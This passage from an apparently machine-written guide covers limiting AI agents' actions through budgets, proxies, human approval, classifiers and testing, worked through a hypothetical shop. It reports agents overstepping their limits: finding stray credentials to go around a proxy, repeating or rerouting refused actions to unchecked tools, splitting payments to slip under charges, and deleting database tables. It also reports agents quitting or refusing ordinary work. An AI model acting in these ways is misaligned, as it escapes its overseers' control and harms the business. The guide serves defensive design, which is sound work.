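Crashed pods count against a disruption budget, according to the guide *Kubernetes PodDisruptionBudgets*. If four of seven pods must stay running and one has already crashed, a caller can remove only two more. A limit on the agent's own actions would not account for the crash, because the agent didn't cause it. But requiring a minimum number of running pods doesn't limit the total number of disruptions. An agent could keep removing pods for as long as Kubernetes kept replacing them, so the owner may want a rate limit as well.

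Disruption budgets apply to evictions, the type of request that Kubernetes provides for planned maintenance. *Pod Disruption Budgets* explains that Kubernetes doesn't check the budgets when a caller deletes a pod directly, because it leaves direct deletion available for emergencies. An agent with permission to delete pods can therefore go around the budget with an ordinary command. The owner should let the agent evict pods but not delete them, or add a cap on deletions like Anthropic's.

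#### The S3 outage

After an outage of its S3 storage service on February 28, 2017, Amazon limited how quickly server capacity could be removed and set a minimum that had to remain. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. The employee was authorized to run it and was following an established procedure, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

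Some of those servers supported the system that tracks where S3 stores its data, and others supported the system that allocates space for new data. Both systems had to restart completely. Amazon hadn't done this in its larger regions for years, and it took longer than expected. S3 returned to normal a little over four hours after the command. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its status page for individual services, because the page's controls depended on S3.

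Amazon changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. The slower speed gives people more time to notice a mistake, and the minimum protects the service even if nobody does. Neither limit depends on who runs the command or why, so both would work as well for an agent as for a person.

Amazon put these limits in the tool that removes servers, and said it was checking its other tools for similar protections. A limit in a tool covers only the people and programs that use it. If the servers' own control system enforced the minimum, one check would cover every tool.

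### Credentials that bypass the proxy

A proxy's main weakness is that it can't limit calls that don't pass through it. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a proxy holding the company's official credentials would have had no record of that token. Atomix and Cordon have the same weakness because they control only the calls that go through their software.

Owners can reduce this risk by deleting old keys and keeping the remaining ones off any machine the agent can search. If the resource can restrict connections by network address, the owner can set it to accept connections only from the proxy, so that a stolen key would not work from the agent's own machine.

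The owner should also set limits in the resource itself, in case the agent finds a key it can use. These limits should protect the data whatever credential the caller presents. If the agent logs in as somebody else, a rule that nobody may delete more than ten records an hour still works, but a rule that limits only the support agent does not.

Even that rule fails if the agent finds an administrator's credential that can switch it off. Only a separate account should therefore be able to change a limit, and neither the agent nor the proxy should hold its credentials.

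### The shop's checks

The shop moves its three credentials out of the agents' software and into a proxy, which also connects to the shared ledger. It then divides its checks as follows:

| Check | Place |
|---|---|
| When a customer deserves a refund, and why | Prompt |
| At most $100 in refunds per order | Proxy |
| At most $1,000 in refunds in 24 hours, and $200 for each copy | Proxy |
| At most 150 emails in 24 hours, and 30 for each copy | Proxy |
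| No refund larger than the original payment | Payment company |
| One order per edit, and no deletions | Database |
| At most 20 address changes in 24 hours | Database |

The proxy stamps each call with the number of the copy that made it, so a copy can't use another's $200. Before it sends a refund, it rereads the order to check that nobody else has refunded the item. It sends the customer's confirmation email only after the payment company accepts the refund.

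The new limit of 20 address changes a day leaves plenty of room, since customers rarely request more than five, and it stops a faulty copy of the agent from misdirecting every parcel. It applies to the database login that all ten copies share, so employees with their own logins can still make changes.

Refunds remain the weakest point. The payment company blocks only refunds larger than the original payment, so the shop's $100 and $1,000 limits exist only in the proxy. An agent that found an old payment key could bypass both limits, so the shop cancels every existing key and creates a new one that only the proxy holds.

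## What happens at the limit: refusal, fallback and human approval

When an action would exceed its budget, the software can refuse it, delay it until the budget refills, ask a person to approve it, or take a weaker action instead.

Refusal is enough when the agent had no good reason to act, as with a second refund for the same broken mug. Actions that will still make sense later can be delayed. A $30 refund that would exceed what's left of today's limit can usually wait until tomorrow, but a new address for a parcel that ships within the hour can't. Before a delayed action runs, the software rechecks the data, as it does for any refund.

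### Safe defaults

Chen sets a safe default, or weaker substitute, for each risk class:

| Class | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Read-only, addition, small payment | The action itself, which carries no charge |
| Reversible change | A preview that records what the edit would change |
| Destructive change | A log entry that describes the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | A draft for a person to approve |
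| External commitment | A request to a designated person, while the agent pauses |

An owner can make a default stricter, for example by taking an offline backup whenever the agent proposes to drop a table.

A safe default preserves most of the agent's work. If the shop's agent can't send a $150 refund, it can still draft one by finding the payment and filling in the amount, so a person only has to check it. But if nobody opens the draft, the customer gets no refund and may not know why.

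Wrongful refusals therefore need to count as losses too. Chen's simulation of five customer-service requests charges a loss for wrongly refusing a customer as well as for wrongly paying one, because otherwise software that blocked everything would score best. The average loss was $302 with no budget limit, $52 with a budget of 400 units and $13 with a budget of 100. The smallest budgets still did best, which suggests that the invented penalty for refusals was small compared with the cost of bad payments. A business that loses customers over refused refunds might do better with larger budgets.

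### How carefully people approve

Most of these fallbacks eventually ask a person to decide, and people have limited attention. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may take more care with their own systems than in a paid exercise, but that wouldn't easily explain the decline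 within a session.

Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. These reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

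Asking for approval less often may not be enough to fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

| How people gave permission | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
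|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| They decided on actions that a model had flagged | 10 | 53.9% |
| They wrote standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People could set each standing rule to "allow," "ask" or "never," and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them later, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the rules did worst. The study also took only about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure fatigue.

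### The shop's approval load

If the shop asked a person to approve all 400 of the agents' daily steps, at 30 seconds each, the decisions would take 200 minutes a day. Many of the requests would be order lookups. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20 once they had seen 50 prompts, and the shop's approver would still have 350 requests to review at that point.

The shop instead requires human approval for about three actions a day: one refund above $100 and two emails to someone other than the customer who wrote in, such as a courier. The approver spends two minutes on each, or six minutes a day, which is enough time to read the ticket and open the order.

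Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so the shop limits approvals too. Employees can approve at most $500 a day in refunds the agents have drafted, and anything beyond that goes to the owner.

### A model as the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, handles most approvals. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip the check. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

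In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code submission hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

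In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, compared with 13.6% for the testers themselves. It still let about one in nine through, and a classifier doesn't limit the damage those commands can do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An action budget is useful whether a person or a classifier approves the actions, because it also limits the mistakes that either one misses.

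### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion. The firm's British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated.

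The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed all the others with a single click, without scrolling down.

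The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but it gave no total because of the missing data. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

Other controls stopped most of those orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and canceled the rest. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the pop-up may have trained traders to override warnings.

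Better warnings would have helped, but a person can also dismiss a warning that displays the correct number, as happened with the second pop-up. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and the London desk added one 11 days after the error.

### What an approver has to see

Approval requests often show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 such cases among its 290 reports of damaged files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

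A useful request shows:

- the exact objects affected, such as the customer, the order and the payment;
- how many there are, and their total value;
- whether somebody can undo the action, and until when;
- how much of the budget is left.

Trusted software should fill in the facts in an approval request from live data, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. It should also combine similar actions into one request, because a series of separate pop-ups would encourage employees to click through them quickly. If refunds for a faulty batch of mugs have used all but $10 of the day's limit and seven customers are still waiting for $30 each, an employee should see one request for $210. The request should list the seven customers, show the $10 left, and note that the shop can recover the money only if the customers return it.

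An approval should also cover only the action that the person saw. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and to the data at that moment, and lets the agent use it once. This rule can be inconvenient. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, which then failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking, and the software blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. Asking again is still safer, since a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

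### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that has been refused an action still has an unfinished task and other tools, so it may keep trying. Chen's persistence index is the average number of further actions the agent proposes after its first refusal, counting only actions that carry a charge. A run without a refusal scores zero.

Chen tested three models on a live database with a budget too small for the actions they wanted. In one task, they had to remove a table that looked unused but wasn't. In the other, they had to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each score is the average of five runs:

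| Model | Removing the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The models' ranking reverses between the tasks, so the index doesn't show that any one model is more persistent in general. With so few runs, some of the differences may also be due to chance. The index counts trying a safer alternative the same as repeating the refused action, so a high score isn't always bad.

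The budget prevented the loss in all 30 of these runs, however persistent the model was. When Chen raised the budget enough to cover deleting the table, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two.

#### Whether to explain the refusal

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks and compared bare refusals with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that the agents later corrected rose from 34 to 48. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no checks, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. The largest model, however, did worse with explanations than with bare refusals.

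*KAIJU* (2026) takes the opposite approach and returns only a generic error, so that the agent can't learn where the boundary lies and rephrase its command. That makes sense for a filter that recognizes dangerous commands by their text, but hiding a numerical limit has little benefit, because knowing that the ceiling is $100 per order doesn't help the shop's agent get around it.

#### Detours and quitting

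An agent may also find another route that lacks the original check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may switch to an upload tool that doesn't require a scan. In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

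After a refusal, Anthropic's software instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run.

People also need a way to say what they are refusing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach. If an employee rejects an email to a courier because the address is wrong, the agent should correct the address. If the employee rejects it because the shop doesn't share customers' details with that courier, the agent shouldn't try the courier's web form either.

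Sometimes the agent should stop and report the problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, fails an agent that works around a broken tool and presents the result as complete. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (October 2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested whether permission to quit makes agents safer. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks, and another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

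Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit when they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks under the stricter instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Some of the open models almost never quit. All these models are now old. An instruction to quit is still a prompt, so it can reduce the number of refusals but can't replace the limit.

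### What refusals cost

Strict limits can stop useful work. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything, and gave them nobody to ask. The share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the fleet simulation, a shared budget blocked most of the orders in a burst. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* and found that the developers often controlled risk by restricting the autonomy that made their agents useful.

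A badly written rule can stop an agent completely. *NOMOS* describes a draft rule that blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity. That included the two tools that looked customers up, so no customer could have proved their identity. The researchers' software caught the error before anyone used the rule.

A shared limit also lets attackers block other customers' refunds. Ten false claims of $100 each would use up the shop's $1,000 for the day, and honest customers would have to wait. The limit for each copy of the agent doesn't prevent this, because the claims can go to different copies. The shop could limit refunds to $400 a day for customers who placed their first order in the past month. That would leave $600, an ordinary day's refunds, for everyone else, although an attacker with older accounts could still use up that money.

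Refusals also lead people to make permanent exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Citigroup had a similar problem with a control that suspended orders for a stock when its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

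### Recording exceptions

An exception should have an expiry date and be recorded separately. Suppose an employee approves a $500 refund. If the software charges it to the agents' budget, it uses up half the day's allowance and blocks 16 ordinary refunds. If the software leaves it out without recording it elsewhere, the ledger understates what the shop has at risk. One approved $150 refund a day adds up to $4,500 over 30 days, none of which would count against the $1,000 daily limit.

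The shop therefore keeps approved refunds in a second ledger with the $500 daily limit, and adds the two ledgers to get its total exposure. The agents' refunds can't exceed $1,500 a day without the owner's involvement. Each entry records the approver, the exact action, the reason, and the budget before and after. Chen likewise keeps a permanent record of decisions, separate from the debugging logs that engineers may delete.

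The record also shows how people approve. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and reviewing long runs of approvals again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether each person disagrees with the agent less often over time. If the shop's employees approve the same kind of exception 20 times in a month and a check finds no mistakes, the owner should consider raising the limit.

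The shop's rules at the limit are:

| Action | What the software does | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 on one order | Saves a draft | An employee, up to $500 a day in total |
| A refund that would take the day's total past $1,000 | Holds it until there is room | An employee, within the same $500 |
| An email to anyone except the customer who wrote | Saves a draft | An employee |
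| An email past the daily limit | Saves a draft | An employee, after checking why there are so many |
| An address change past the daily limit | Records the old and new addresses and alerts staff | An employee, before the parcel ships |
| A deletion | Logs the request | The owner |

The agent gets the reason for each refusal. After three refusals on one ticket, the software passes the ticket to an employee.

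## Testing whether the limits work

The shop could have made a mistake in choosing its limits, setting up the software that enforces them or deciding what happens when an agent reaches one. A limit might block refunds that customers deserve, or a faulty agent might get past it. The shop can look for these problems by causing mistakes on purpose in a copy of its systems and by checking how the limits affect ordinary work.

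### What to measure

The shop needs five measures from the same test:

- Loss prevented is the loss without limits minus the loss with them, for the same mistakes.
- Ordinary work completed is the share of legitimate tickets that the agent finishes.
- Wrongful refusals are blocked actions that a careful employee would have allowed.
- Approvals requested are the decisions that people have to make each day.
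- Irreversible actions after the first error are those that take effect before the agent stops.

The amount of loss prevented means little by itself, because a system that refuses everything prevents all of it. When Du and colleagues tested the Tool Filter defense on the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks either. Counting completed work can also miss wrongful refusals, because an employee may step in and issue a refund that the software blocked.

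To count irreversible actions, the tester has to define when the first error occurs and when the run stops. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) counts a run as compromised as soon as the agent selects an attacker's tool, even if the agent later reverses that choice. In *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, the software checks its limits on tokens, time and tool calls only between steps, so one long call can run well past a limit. The shop should let any running call finish and include its effects in the count.

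The log should also record why each run ended. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, describes a system with separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. The system can report which budget stopped it. Without that record, a tester might think the refund limit stopped a run that had actually run out of tokens.

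### The authority frontier

Chen measures the trade-off between safety and usefulness with a curve called the authority frontier. It shows how much the software lets an agent do at each budget B:

ρ(B) = average over runs of (weight of the charged actions released ÷ weight of the charged actions requested)

The weights depend on the risk class and, for payments, on the amount. If all the weights are equal, ρ(B) is simply the share of charged actions that go through. Chen also reports the budget needed to release half of the requested authority, and did so for four sets of tasks:

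| Tasks | Budget that releases 50% | Budget that releases 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated refunds | 289 | 867 |
| Recorded retail service | 576 | 1,079 |
| Recorded airline service | 1,014 | Not reached |
| Database maintenance | 6,457 | Not reached |

The budgets are in Chen's units of risk, not dollars. Releasing half of the database tasks takes 22 times the budget needed to release half of the refunds, which Chen attributes to how irreversible the worst database actions are. One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but Chen also reports that 55% of the database tasks were released at a budget of 8,000, which supports the 6,457 in the table.

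A higher curve isn't always better, because a fraudulent refund raises it as much as a deserved refund of the same size. An owner still has to measure losses and completed work separately.

#### The database replay

For the database tasks, Chen first let three models work without limits on four kinds of maintenance, such as cleaning up old data or making an urgent fix. Chen recorded 30 runs for each combination of model and maintenance type, 360 in total. Chen then replayed the same requests at different budgets, so any difference between budgets came from the limit and not from chance variation in the models.

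| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53.3% |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, increased the share of destructive runs from zero to more than half. Deleting a table uses about 6,359 of the budget, so the software refuses every deletion until the budget exceeds that amount, when an agent that hasn't used any of its budget can delete a table.

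A pooled budget makes it hard to allow row cleanups while blocking table deletions. In a related live test, agents that cleaned up rows used about 5,750 units, not much less than the charge for deleting a table, so only a narrow range of budgets allows a cleanup but not a deletion. An owner who wanted to allow two cleanups would need about 11,500 units, which is more than enough to delete a table. A second key for deletions would remove this conflict.

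The replay also shows that preventing deletions doesn't prevent all loss. Losses began at a budget of 5,750, because changing the wrong rows costs money too. A budget of 8,000 prevented only about 12% of the average loss without limits, which was about $1,075 across the three models.

The recorded airline tasks showed a similar jump. Raising the budget from 500 to 750 put some flight bookings within the limit, and Chen's estimate of the loss rose from 25 to 356.

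*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found the same weakness in a limit on error rates. Its software checked the fields of tool calls and aimed to keep violations below 10% overall. The violation rate was only 2.9% because most fields were harmless, but the violations included every field that an attacker had targeted. With a separate limit for each type of field, no attack on a targeted field succeeded.

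#### The refund simulation

The five requests in Chen's refund simulation, which also counts wrongful refusals as losses, are an ordinary return, a refund flagged for fraud, a small goodwill coupon, an address change and an account deletion. Chen compared the budget with no limit and with a fixed cap on each action:

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
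| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The fairest comparison is between the fixed cap and the budget of 700, because they release about the same amount of authority. The loss under the budget was about half the loss under the cap. But Chen reports only one setting of the fixed cap, and a better-chosen cap might have matched the budget. Because the test used five invented requests and invented losses, we can infer little about a real business from the exact figures.

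#### The live database

Replaying requests can't show how a model responds to a refusal, so Chen also ran three models live against a database. Each model did two tasks under five combinations of control and budget, five times each, for a total of 150 runs. Chen assigned a loss of $1,350 to wrongly removing a table and $700 to wrongly cleaning up rows.

The lack of losses in 30 runs at a budget of 500 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two harmful actions each required more than 5,000 units and the budget could never have allowed either. Software that refused every action would have had the same perfect score. The test shows that the refusals held against live models, but not that the budget could separate good changes from bad ones. One of the 30 runs included a failed call to the model's provider, and Chen left that run in the results.

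The live test is more useful for comparing token costs with losses. The 150 runs used 315,623 tokens, or about 2,100 each. At the shop's assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an average run cost about 2 cents, while a mistaken table removal cost $1,350. Even a 5-cent cap, enough for one of the shop's steps, would have let an average run finish.

All three models were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes.

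### The same action in a different form

A limit can work on the obvious version of an action and fail on a disguised one. Chen tested this by sending the software both versions of an action and checking whether the disguised one got a lower charge or did more damage.

One test compared a $500 refund with ten $50 coupons. The refund had a charge of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But coupons of up to $50 carried no charge, and all ten went through. Chen's remedy was to add up a customer's payments and charge for the total E:

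charge = 1.5 × (E − $50), for totals above $50

Ten coupons then cost 1.5 × $450 = 675, the same as the refund. But if the software charged for each coupon as it arrived, the budget would still allow seven, worth $350, before the software refused the eighth. Chen's software therefore calculates the charge for the whole group before it releases any coupon, which it can do only if it can identify which coupons belong together.

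In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software classed the call as an ordinary message to an outside system and charged 230 instead of 1,000, so a budget of 500 allowed it. When Chen made the software read the command inside the call, it charged 1,000 and refused the call. The fix covers only the patterns in the test, and destructive commands can be written in other ways.

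The shop could try the same tricks in its test system by splitting a $300 refund across three copies of the agent, renaming a tool, or sending an address change through the notes field. The tester should know the limits in advance, because an attacker might know them too. When attackers tuned their instructions against RATION, which bases its limits on past runs, their success rate on telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%.

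### Has anyone compared the two budgets?

No published experiment appears to have compared the losses when the same agent makes the same mistakes under a token cap and under action limits, though several studies come close.

RATION has thresholds for both tokens and actions, but Du and colleagues tested them only together. *R³-Bench* limits tokens in one setting and tool actions in another, but it doesn't measure damage.

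Khan compared ways of capping model spending but didn't measure damage to outside systems. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes token budgets designed to withstand attackers who cause retry loops or fill an agent's context with useless text. The software keeps its token ledger separate from its limits on tool calls. It measures success in tokens and completed tasks, and doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the systems it can observe.

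The case for action budgets therefore rests on reasoning from what each budget counts, on real incidents and on separate tests of each control. A business could cheaply compare action budgets and token-cost budgets directly on a copy of its own systems.

### A proposed test for the shop

This is a proposed test that nobody has run. The shop sets up a copy of its order database, an email system that delivers nothing, and a payment account in test mode. Ten copies of the agent work under four arrangements: no limit, the $20 token cap, the action limits, and both. In all four, the agent starts with its original credentials, which allow it to delete orders and refund up to $500 per call. The action limits are the shop's current ones, including the second key for deletions.

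Each arrangement faces five situations:

- On an ordinary day, the agents handle the same 100 tickets.
- In the retry loop, an order lookup keeps failing and one copy keeps trying it.
- For the mistaken deletion, the tester inserts a call that deletes the order table.
- For the filter that matches everything, the tester inserts an address change meant for one order but missing the order number.
- In the burst, a badly worded policy makes all ten copies issue $100 refunds on different orders, one per step.

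Inserting the two destructive calls by hand makes the test fair, since every arrangement faces exactly the same mistake. The expected results are:

| Situation | No limit | Token cap | Action limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 tickets | About 100 tickets, fewer on a busy day | 100 tickets, with three approvals | About 100 tickets, with three approvals |
| Retry loop | $18 an hour in model fees | Stops at about $20 | $18 an hour in model fees | Stops at about $20 |
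| Mistaken deletion | 50,000 orders deleted | 50,000 orders deleted | None deleted | None deleted |
| Filter that matches everything | 50,000 addresses changed | 50,000 addresses changed | None changed | None changed |
| Burst across ten copies | $180,000 refunded in 30 minutes | $40,000 refunded | $1,000 refunded | $1,000 refunded |

The retry loop is the only situation where action limits alone shouldn't help, because failed lookups change nothing and don't count against the limits. The token cap stops the loop, but all ten copies of the agent share that cap, so the other nine would stop working too.

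The shop allows 20 address changes a day. A call with no order number would overwrite all 50,000 addresses, so it tests whether the limit counts orders or calls. If the software counted calls, it would count this as one change and allow it.

In the burst, the token cap reduces the loss because $20 pays for only 400 steps, but the shop would still refund 40 times as much as it would under the action limits.

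The ordinary day shows how much each control interferes with normal work. A token cap that is too tight can hurt an agent's performance. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs used up a cap of 5 million tokens, and some agents did much better when allowed to continue. A looser cap may have no effect. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) set caps of $3 to $10 per task on four benchmarks, and no capped run reached them. The shop's $20 cap is tight, since an ordinary day uses all of it.

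#### What would count against action budgets

The shop should write down in advance which results would change its mind. Action limits would not be justified if the token cap kept losses as low in the deletion, filter and burst tests and the agents finished as much ordinary work. Nor would they be justified if they disrupted that work too much, which the shop might define as more than ten approvals a day or fewer than 95 completed tickets.

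If the agents refunded $1,200 in the burst, the fault would be in the shop's software, not in the idea of a budget. The most likely cause would be two copies of the agent spending the same part of the allowance at once.

Some of these results are nearly certain in advance. If the proxy refuses every deletion, it will refuse the one the tester inserts. The shop will learn more from the ordinary day, from what agents do after a refusal, and from how the ledger behaves when ten copies use it at once.

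Whether the limits are worthwhile also depends on how often each situation happens. If an employee's time costs $30 an hour, three approvals a day, taking six minutes in total, cost about $1,100 a year. In a burst, the action limits prevent $39,000 more in refunds than the token cap does. The shop would have recovered a fifth of that money anyway, so the net saving is $31,200. The approvals therefore save more than they cost if such a burst would otherwise happen more than about once in 28 years. This estimate leaves out the effect of any refunds that the limits delay.

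### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a limit holds in every one of n test runs. The true chance of failure could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have turned up yet. If the chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

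| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | One cell of the shop's test, repeated 20 times |
| 30 | 9.5% | Chen's live database at a budget of 500 |
| 160 | 1.9% | Khan's token cap, tested with live models |
| 300 | 1.0% | Mohammadi's simulated fleet with a shared budget |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler report a bound of 1.3% for their 300 runs because they used the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious formula. Even a 1% failure rate is high if each run represents a day, since it would mean three or four failures a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 82 years at one run a day.

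The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which the limit will be used. Twenty runs of one ticket with the same model may be nearly identical. A clean record covers only the conditions tested. The simulated fleet, for example, often overdrew once a shared cause made recoveries fail.

It is therefore better to cause rare failures than to look for them by running more ordinary days. The tester can request a refund of exactly $100 and another of $100.01, send two requests at the same instant when only $100 remains, and cut the connection after a payment goes out but before the reply comes back. Tests at the exact limit would also catch mistakes like the one in AWS's $500 refund rule.

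### Recorded traffic and trial runs

Before the shop turns on a limit, it can test the limit against its records. A month's log holds about 600 refunds. For each one, the shop can add up the refunds from the previous 24 hours to see whether the $1,000 limit would have blocked it. The shop can then count the blocked refunds and ask an employee which of those customers deserved the money.

Replays can reveal problems that don't show up in overall figures. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) replayed past sessions through software that recommends how many resources each task should get. The recommendations stayed within the overall limits, but 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed tools got too small a tool budget. A fix cut that share to 1.0% but also reduced the estimated savings from 47.2% to 34.9%.

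If the shop uses its records to choose a limit, it should test that limit on different records. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tried seven budgets from 5 to 10,000 and chose 20 as the best balance of safety and usefulness. A budget chosen this way tends to look better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by setting RATION's thresholds from four fifths of the requests and testing them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every request. The shop could set its limits from one month's refunds and check them against the next month's.

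After the replay, the next stage is a trial run with live tickets, in which the proxy records the actions it would have refused but lets them through. Two weeks would cover about 280 refunds, enough for a rough count of wrongful refusals. Like the replay, the trial can't show how agents would respond to a refusal, because they never receive one. *A Stackelberg Framework* includes a similar passive run and concludes only that the software could make and log recommendations without affecting the agents, and that the recommendations stayed within their bounds.

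Limits in log-only mode offer no protection during a trial because they don't block anything. The shop should keep enforcing the ban on deletions and the $100 ceiling throughout, and use log-only mode for limits it is less sure about, such as the $200 for each copy.

### Restore drills

The shop based its estimates on being able to restore the order table from last night's backup and recover a fifth of mistaken refunds. If it can't do both, an agent can stay within its limits and still cost the shop more than the owner agreed to risk.

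A restore drill tests the first assumption. Once a month, an employee rebuilds the database from the backup on a separate machine, compares its order count with the live table's, opens a few recent orders and times the job. The timing matters because the shop may have to close until the restore is finished. The employee should also try to delete a backup with each credential the agents' proxy holds, using a spare copy in case the attempt succeeds.

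Refunds need a different check. The shop can look up its past mistaken refunds and calculate what share of the money customers returned. If it recovered $60 of the last $600 refunded by mistake, the share is a tenth instead of a fifth, and the worst daily loss under the $1,000 limit is $900 instead of $800.

### Retesting after a change

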